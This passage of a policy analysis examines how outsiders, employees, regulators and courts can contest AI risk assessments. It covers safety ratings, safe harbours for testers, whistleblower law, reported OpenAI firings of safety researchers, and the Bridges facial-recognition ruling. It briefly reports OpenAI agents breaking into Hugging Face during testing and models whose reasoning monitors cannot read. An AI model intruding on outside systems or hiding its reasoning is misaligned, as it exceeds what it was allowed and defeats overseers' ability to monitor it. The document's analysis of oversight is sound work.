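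Employees' names fail the first condition, so a developer can remove them. The details of a security flaw fail the second condition if the reviewer can publish how serious the flaw was and another reviewer has confirmed the fix. Anthropic's private August estimate put the acceleration just below 2, but the public version said only that it was less than 2. The more precise estimate met both conditions. METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have removed most of the problem without revealing any research method. If Transluce finds serious deception only in an internal model, that result will meet both conditions for any public claim about OpenAI's models as a whole, but not for a claim about the released ones.

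How much a secret matters depends on the conclusion readers are trying to judge. They don't need to know how Anthropic sped up its research to accept that its models have been improving about twice as fast, because METR published the measurement, its interval and its main weaknesses. To judge whether the acceleration will continue, they would need to know whether it came from a few gains that the company can't repeat or from a self-reinforcing process. Anthropic withheld the analysis that could help them decide. The public must rely on METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though METR also admitted that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

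## Challenge by outside researchers, raters and employees

A reviewer who signs an agreement with a developer gets evidence, but the developer gets some control over what the reviewer sees and publishes. Outside researchers, raters and employees can contest a risk assessment without such an agreement. Raters can compare a developer's public documents with its promises, researchers can test the products it sells, and employees may already have information that a reviewer would have to request.

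### Grading the public record

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades leading developers twice a year. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

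| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If all seven experts graded every domain and the domains count equally, one expert who raised one grade by a full letter would add

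$$\frac{1}{7 \times 6} \approx 0.024$$

to the overall score. Two such changes would have given Anthropic a B-. Large differences are much more secure. To bring Mistral level with Anthropic, the experts would have had to raise their 42 grades for Mistral by more than two full letters on average.

Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey, which is reasonable evidence of openness, but also for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. A company could assess its risks carefully and still decline to sign.

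*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated only the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers who disagree can see exactly where. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

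One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer. The rater looks in the company's framework for a passage about such a post, decides whether the post qualifies, and judges how fully the company describes it. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, presumably for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail.

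The score depends on the rater's judgement, although anyone can check whether the passage exists. Anthropic's officer decides together with the chief executive whether a risk report is adequate. A rater who thinks a risk officer should be independent of the chief executive might give that arrangement 25%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, this 50-point drop would lower Anthropic's total by only about 0.8 percentage points. A rater who was stricter on every criterion would lower the total much more.

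Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which they take as a sign that higher scores are feasible. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the best of 12 scores is often one that the rater gave generously. If 12 equally good frameworks received scores with random errors of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest would be about 16 points too high on average, and averaging over many criteria would not remove the bias. The real bias is probably smaller, since many companies plainly had nothing to score.

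Anthropic came first in both exercises, but the two exercises are not fully independent. The four indicators in the index's safety framework domain have the same names as the four dimensions in the paper by Stelling and colleagues.

Ratings like these are good at exposing missing, vague or abandoned promises. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. They found that xAI had no test data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Such wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise.

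But a rater who works from documents can't tell whether a company does what it says. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a longer framework without changing anything else.

OpenAI's rating shows how hard it is to judge a company's risk assessment from outside. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing the company's broad tests and its work with external testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress say that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter,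 which cites The New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The index's reviewers focused on roughly the right issue when they advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand rather than afterwards. But they could not have known about the warnings, and they would probably have given a lower grade for risk assessment if they had.

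### Testing products without permission

A researcher with an ordinary account can produce evidence that the developer never published. But the most useful tests often break the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. To find out whether a chatbot's safeguards stop people from getting help with a weapon, for example, a researcher has to try to get that help. The developer can close the account, which ends the research, or threaten to sue. American laws against computer intrusion predate chatbots, and a researcher can't be sure how a court would apply them to someone who uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

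Few researchers need to be sued for this to matter. Suppose that 200 people would like to test a product and that each has a 2% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. The chance that nobody finds it is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 2\%$$

If 200 outside testers each have an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If the terms of service deter nine out of ten of them, 20 testers remain, and that chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a developer that discourages testing can't fairly cite the absence of reported flaws as evidence of safety.

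In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal and a technical "safe harbour". Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because the company's software cannot easily tell a researcher asking about nerve agents from a criminal asking the same question. The letter's organisers suggested that companies let independent institutions vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

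Around that time, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, although it remained unclear exactly which tests this covered. Other developers also protect researchers who report conventional security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' data. Protection for people who study what a model says or does is less common and often less clear. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still listed clear safe harbours for outside evaluators among the measures policymakers should consider.

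A company that voluntarily grants a safe harbour can withdraw it, usually decides for itself who acted in good faith, and can't promise that a prosecutor or copyright owner won't take legal action. A law could fix some of these problems, but it would have to define good faith without giving criminals an excuse.

Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with including catastrophic risks in its bounty programme. A bounty can attract skilled people better than a safe harbour can, but it lets the company choose the target and often control publication. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a general way around its biological safeguards, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Their work may have made the product safer, but it gave the public little basis for contesting OpenAI's claims about it.

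The usual procedure for reporting flaws comes from computer security. The researcher tells the company privately, the company reproduces the flaw and fixes it, and the researcher publishes after an agreed delay. This works less well for AI models. The company may block the prompt in the report but miss a paraphrase of it, so the researcher should test variations after the fix. The same prompt may also work on a competitor's model, and the competitor will not hear about it unless somebody passes the report on.

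Risk assessments also need a step in which the developer decides whether the flaw contradicts something it has published. A developer that claims its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests should revisit that claim when an outsider defeats them, even if it fixes the flaw the same afternoon. Anthropic made this kind of revision when it raised a risk rating because of the gap in its classifier, though it apparently found that gap itself.

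Testing by outsiders is most useful for challenging claims about released safeguards. One working attack is enough to refute a claim that no attack works. Outside testing is much less useful for challenging claims about what happens inside the company. A researcher can't test an unreleased model or measure what a released model could do without its safeguards. The researcher also can't easily check whether the developer monitors its customers for misuse. If nobody closes the researcher's account after a series of dangerous requests, the monitoring may have missed them, or staff may have noticed the requests and recognised that they came from a researcher.

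### What the law lets employees disclose

Some errors in a risk assessment are hard for anyone but a particular employee to spot. When Anthropic counted a missing survey response as negative, the person who had left the question blank could have noticed the mistake in the published total. Employees also know how their company carried out its tests. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had sped through its safety testing of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns about the timing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements with its staff were illegally restrictive.

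Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but don't have to be right. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed.

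The law protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to outside reviewers such as METR. So an employee who tells METR, without permission, that the company left a failed test out of its risk report probably can't rely on this law, even though METR may be the organisation best able to understand the problem. The law probably also doesn't protect an employee who reports an error that is embarrassing but neither illegal nor dangerous enough to qualify.

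The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader in that it can protect someone who goes public, though usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it too mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a developer can publish a badly reasoned risk assessment without breaking any law.

A developer has fair reasons to limit what employees can disclose. Staff who can see its training methods could do real damage by sharing them, and an employee may mistake an ordinary disagreement for a scandal. A formal whistleblowing policy doesn't guarantee that employees who speak up will be protected. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

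### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of what happened. Over the summer, Balesni and others had urged AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said he shared his own version with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. METR then hired Greenblatt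 as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, during which Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the report's source. Its security staff asked the three researchers and others to come to meetings, and had the three unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

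OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. The company told NPR that they broke the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published the specific violations. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to the researchers' communication with METR.

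Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI made that link in private. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property.

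Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

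In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

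The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a message to Greenblatt could have been part of Korbak's job and still have broken a rule about where to discuss it. OpenAI's statement to NPR suggests that some of the alleged violations involved the outside evaluators. The timing fits OpenAI's account fairly well, because the investigation followed a leak, but it also fits the researchers' account, because all three had been outspoken about safety and the leak could have been a pretext. The use of disappearing messages is also ambiguous. Korbak called it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but it erased messages that might have cleared him.

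In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Thezvi mostly sides with the researchers because of OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. Thezvi concedes that OpenAI may have good reasons it can't easily make public. Even so, the company could give them to the three researchers, who already know whatever secrets they handled. Balesni invited it to do so in writing.

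On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why this justified dismissal. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. No reply appears to be public, and no court or independent investigator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals. California sued OpenAI that month over its safety culture and 80 incidents, according to ITPro, but those are allegations too.

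"Whistleblower" may also be the wrong word, since the three say they shared nothing confidential with outsiders. SB 53 could still matter if they were fired for raising a serious danger with their superiors. They would first have to show that their concerns about monitoring amounted to a report of a specific and substantial danger, which is far from certain, and that this report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and to do so it would have to produce the details it has so far kept to itself.

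Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made outside reviews less informative. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Embedded reviewers depend on employees to tell them about failed tests or warnings that managers ignored, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired have good reason to say nothing. Reviewers may not notice, because a frightened employee can give the same answer as one with nothing to report.

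The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research contains clearer rules, but they are restrictive. As thezvi quotes them, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

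## Rights to comment, complain and go to court

A researcher who finds a fault in a developer's assessment usually cannot make the developer reply. But the law sometimes entitles people affected by a public body's AI system to read the system's assessment, comment on it, complain about it or ask a court to review it. These rights mostly concern governments, because public bodies must stay within their legal powers and follow fair procedures. Companies do not generally owe these duties to people who worry about their products.

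### What the public can read

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish the final results of an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated system into use, and to update the assessment if the system's function or scope changes. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a work permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. In June 2025 the government amended the directive and added more detailed questions.

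The published assessments have some practical use. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads them to understand how algorithms influence his clients' cases, including decisions on whether they may work or must separate from their families.

It is much harder to tell how many assessments are missing. Western News (2024) reported in April 2024 that departments had published only 18, five years after the directive began. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 of its AI systems. Comparing the two figures doesn't give the share of required assessments that departments had done, because the register includes systems still in development and many that make no decisions about anyone, and it came out 19 months after the count of 18.

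*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and classed 86% of the systems as internal. That figure doesn't show which systems need an assessment, since a tool that only officials use may still influence their decisions about the public. The fields the paper lists include each system's purpose, users and data sources, but no link to an impact assessment. Adding one would let anyone see which assessments were missing.

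Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because it describes the technology but gives little information about the discretion, training and uncertainty of the officials who use it. This is a fair description, although the government had a different purpose in mind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work.

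The EU will publish less. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

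The public does not receive that document. A public authority must put a summary of its findings in an EU database, but a bank or insurer need not. Police, migration and border authorities register their systems in a closed section of the database and don't have to include the summary even there. Outsiders will therefore know least about these systems, which include some of those that can do people the most harm.

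Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Article 27 duty to 2 December 2027. Some governments have tried similar assessments voluntarily. A Government of the Netherlands (2024) report on a Dutch pilot recommended working out how the country's own rights assessment related to Article 27 and to the other assessments officials must complete. It also suggested more coordination between municipalities that use the same algorithm, which could mean critics don't have to raise the same objection with each municipality.

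### Comment before the decision

Comments are most useful before a public body commits to a system. Canada requires expert comment at this stage for any system at impact level 2 or above. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one expert reviews a system at level 2 or 3, and at least two write independent reports on a system at level 4. They check the department's answers to the questionnaire, confirm the impact level and look for gaps in compliance. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department deals with the problem. This is sensible because a department that scores its system too low escapes some of the later safeguards.

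The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary with reasons for withholding the rest, before the system goes into use. But it chooses the reviewer, decides whether any conflict of interest is acceptable, and may pay for the work. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict. It recommends reviewers from outside the department, though they may come from elsewhere in government.

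The department must also respond in writing, either committing to changes or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The guide encourages but does not require it to publish this response, so readers may learn that a reviewer found a major problem without learning whether anyone fixed it. The review and response go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who under the 2023 directive is normally also responsible for the assessment. A reviewer's objection can therefore delay a launch only if the programme's management takes it seriously. At the top two levels, a more senior authority must approve the system: the department's deputy head at level 3 and the Treasury Board at level 4.

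People the system will affect have no comparable right to comment. The guide recommends including them "where possible". Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't require consultation either, although the Act's preamble suggests it. EU data protection law goes slightly further. It requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but leaves organisations to decide when that is.

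American environmental law has long given the public a stronger position. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency planning a major project with significant environmental effects, such as a highway, must write an environmental impact statement. In the traditional procedure, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and answers the substantive ones in the final version. Opponents can then ask a court to set aside the approval if they think the agency overlooked a serious effect. The agency's answers make such a challenge much easier, because the court can see which objections the agency knew about and how it dealt with them.

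This procedure has well-known drawbacks. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Agencies that expect a lawsuit also document even minor effects in case a judge asks about them. Final statements averaged more than 600 pages, and few people living near a project will read that much. Congress set limits on length and time in 2023.

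The courts mainly check whether an agency followed the procedure. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, and in 2025 it told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a statement should cover. An agency may therefore still go ahead with a project after accurately describing the serious damage it would cause.

A four-year wait would make no sense for an AI model that its developer will replace within months. But the comment period accounts for little of that delay, as its usual minimum was 45 days. A public body could probably copy the comment period, without the 600 pages, for a benefits or policing system that may stay in use for years.

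Comments also achieve little if the assessment begins after officials have decided what to do. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, cites research showing that regulatory impact assessments in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start late in policy development. It also reports that, according to much of the literature, governments often do such assessments minimally. These were not assessments of AI, but there is nothing about AI that makes officials more likely to start early.

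### Complaints to an authority

Someone who misses the chance to comment, or never had one, may be able to complain to a regulator. A complaint is cheaper than going to court, and the regulator can demand documents that the complainant can't see.

Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. A campaign group or an academic could therefore complain even if the suspected breach hasn't harmed them. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the regulator must tell complainants the outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Where an AI system uses personal data, a data protection complaint may therefore be the better choice.

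The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Article 27 duty to carry out a rights assessment does not begin until December 2027. Until then, a complaint that a city's assessment is missing or inadequate will fail because the Act does not require the city to have one.

The Act has separate routes for general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI make. Under Article 89, companies that build such a model into their own products can complain to the European Commission's AI Office. They must identify the provision they think the developer broke and give their reasons. These companies may know a lot about a model's faults, but they depend on the developer for the model and may hesitate to complain.

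Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn, but it doesn't have to. Both routes have been open since August 2026. An outside researcher who disagrees with a developer's risk assessment can't use either directly, but could send the evidence to members of the panel.

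A regulator can also support a case that someone else brings. For example, the UK's Information Commissioner joined a case against police facial recognition to argue that the police had assessed the risks badly.

### The Bridges case

South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Officers mounted cameras on vehicles or poles at public events, and software compared the passing faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. An officer checked each possible match before anyone acted on it. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people of no interest to them. The software deleted the data on unmatched faces immediately.

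Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras had captured his face twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition three months later. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he asked for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. He lost in September 2019 before two judges, including Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the Nimrod inquiry. According to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, on the barristers' blog Panopticon, the police's data protection documents "just about passed muster" in that ruling. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

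One of those grounds concerned the data protection impact assessment. British law requires the police to write one before they process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must assess the risks and say how they will address them.

The police had acknowledged that people might find the technology intrusive and that the right to private life was relevant, and had made clear that they intended to scan as many faces as possible. The court therefore found some of the criticisms of the assessment unjustified. But the police had assumed that their use of the cameras would be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and so would not infringe anyone's right to privacy.

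The court found that the assumption about lawfulness was wrong. The rules left officers too much freedom to decide where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, especially in a category for people they wanted intelligence about. Because the police had assumed their rules were adequate, they had not properly assessed the risks this freedom created or planned measures against them. The court called this failure an "inevitable consequence" of the gaps in the rules.

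In safety-case terms, Bridges had found a defeater for one of the premises. He did not have to show that anyone had come to harm or that the police had their facts wrong. However, the ruling gives little guidance on how thorough an assessment must be. If the rules on watchlists and locations had been clear, the court might have accepted the same assessment. In light of the case, the law firm Gowling WLG's *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020) advises organisations to assume in their assessments that the technology is likely to infringe the right to privacy.

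### Whether the software was biased

Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies could disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The police had written an equality assessment in April 2017, found nothing that seemed to need investigation, and never written another. Bridges argued that they had never tried to find out whether their software was biased, without claiming that it was.

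The police relied on a review by one of their officers, who had studied 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias. Of these, 208 were false, 124 of them for men and 84 for women. The court replied that nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If women made up a share *s* of the crowd, the rate of false alerts per woman, relative to the rate per man, was

$$\frac{84/s}{124/(1-s)}$$

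If women made up half the crowd, this ratio is 0.68, meaning the software wrongly flagged women less often than men. If they made up only 30%, the ratio is 1.58, meaning it wrongly flagged women much more often. The two rates are equal if women made up about 40% of the crowd. The officer's figures are compatible with all three cases. Nobody could recover the missing numbers, because the police had deleted the data on unmatched faces to protect privacy.

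It would have been better to test the software itself, but the manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of the faces it had used for training. One of its managers told the court that they included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not try to settle the disagreement. They accepted that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but held that it did not excuse the police, who had their own duty and could not delegate it to a supplier.

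This is the strongest part of the ruling for anyone who wants to contest an assessment. If a supplier won't answer a reasonable question about bias in its AI system, the public body buying the system has to find another way to check, or risk acting unlawfully. However, the court required the police only to take reasonable steps to investigate the question, not to reach a particular answer.

Canada tries to prevent this problem when departments buy software. The 2023 directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary components and to let outside parties audit those components when necessary. The clause does not mention training data, so it might not have produced the details Jain wanted. But a department with the software can run it on a balanced set of faces and count the errors, which measures bias more directly than examining the training data would.

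### What followed

Bridges obtained only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Both sides had agreed that no other remedy was necessary, and the court adopted the wording that the police proposed. It did not ban facial recognition, and it rejected his argument that the two deployments had been disproportionate. The judgment came two years and eight months after the first deployment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) welcomed the judgment as a useful step towards a clear legal framework.

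The police later filled both gaps the court had identified. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and locations. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also commissioned tests of the NEC software from the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, which published the results in 2023. At the setting the police planned to use, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by race or sex, but at lower settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. South Wales Police continued to use the technology.

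The police had better evidence after the case, although supporters of the technology could say that the case changed little. The police had been relying on one officer's count of alerts, and afterwards they had a controlled test that showed which settings to avoid. The court did not order that test, and the police might have commissioned one eventually anyway, but the original assessment should have contained that kind of evidence.

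### Which routes can overturn an assessment

The table compares what an objector can achieve by each route.

| Route | Who can use it | What must happen next | Can it overturn the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication in Canada | Anyone can read the results | Nothing | No |
| Peer review in Canada | An expert the department chooses | The department writes a response | Only if the department agrees |
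| Public comment on a US environmental statement | Anyone, in the traditional procedure | The agency answers substantive comments | Not directly, but it prepares a court case |
| Article 85 complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The authority takes it into account | Only if the authority acts |
| Article 89 complaint | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | The AI Office considers it | Only if the Commission acts |
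| Article 90 alert | The scientific panel | The Commission may investigate | Only if the Commission acts |
| Judicial review in England | Someone with a sufficient interest, if the court gives permission | The court rules on the lawfulness of the decision | Yes, on legal grounds |

Only a court has to decide whether the objector is right. Comments and complaints can still matter, because a regulator that chooses to act can often do more than a judge and can look at the substance of the risk assessment, but an objector can't make it act.

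Winning in court may not change the decision, because a judge who finds an assessment inadequate normally leaves the public body to write a better one, and the public body can then decide the same way again. The route to court is less direct in Canada, where the 2023 directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision about them but gives nobody a right to challenge the assessment behind it. The directive is a government policy rather than a statute, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks it. A lawyer can still use a published assessment as evidence that an individual decision was unfair.

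None of these court routes can be used to challenge a developer's risk report. Someone who thinks Anthropic has rated a danger too low can't seek judicial review, because Anthropic is a private company and its rating is not a government decision. A person injured by a model might sue for damages, and an investor or customer might sue over a misleading statement. Each would have to prove much more than that the assessment was poor, and the injured person could sue only after suffering the harm the assessment was supposed to prevent.

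## Which audits the law requires and who must answer the findings

A developer can usually ignore a critical review. Anthropic let METR examine its reports and replied, though no law required it to do either. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside checks, but they have done much less to make developers respond to the findings.

### Compliance and correctness

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires. A developer can pass one and still fail a review of whether the risk is as low as it claims. For example, a compliance auditor might have found that the right people approved Anthropic's February report and released it on time, even though METR judged the report's evidence on automated research inadequate.

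A clean compliance audit therefore reveals little about the risk itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader puts the chance of an unacceptable risk at 15%, and that 90% of developers with safe models pass a compliance audit, as do 80% of those with unsafe ones. After a pass, the reader's estimate is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.90} \approx 14\%$$

In the earlier worked example, the same 15% fell to about 7% when a good reviewer examined the conclusion and raised no objection. Compliance audits are still useful, because a framework protects people only if it is followed, but most readers care about a different question.

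### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as from models helping with biological weapons. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

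Signatories promise in Appendix 3.5 of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) that qualified independent evaluators will test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer picks the evaluators and explains its choice to the European Commission's AI Office. It must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal computations and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. The evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, though the code does not specify whether a fee for the work counts as such dependence.

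There are two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It applies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk), and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which is too strong, because the developer makes the judgement itself and then has to justify it to the AI Office.

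The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had an outside evaluation. A newer reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, which should stop a developer from using one exempt model to exempt the next. In practice, the exemption should mostly cover smaller models, because a developer's new flagship normally scores higher than its predecessors.

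The other exemption applies if the developer looks for evaluators and finds none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify how much weight to give it. A developer that offered evaluators unattractive terms might well find none. The European think tank interface had recommended only one exemption, for developers that found no evaluators after a similar four-week search.

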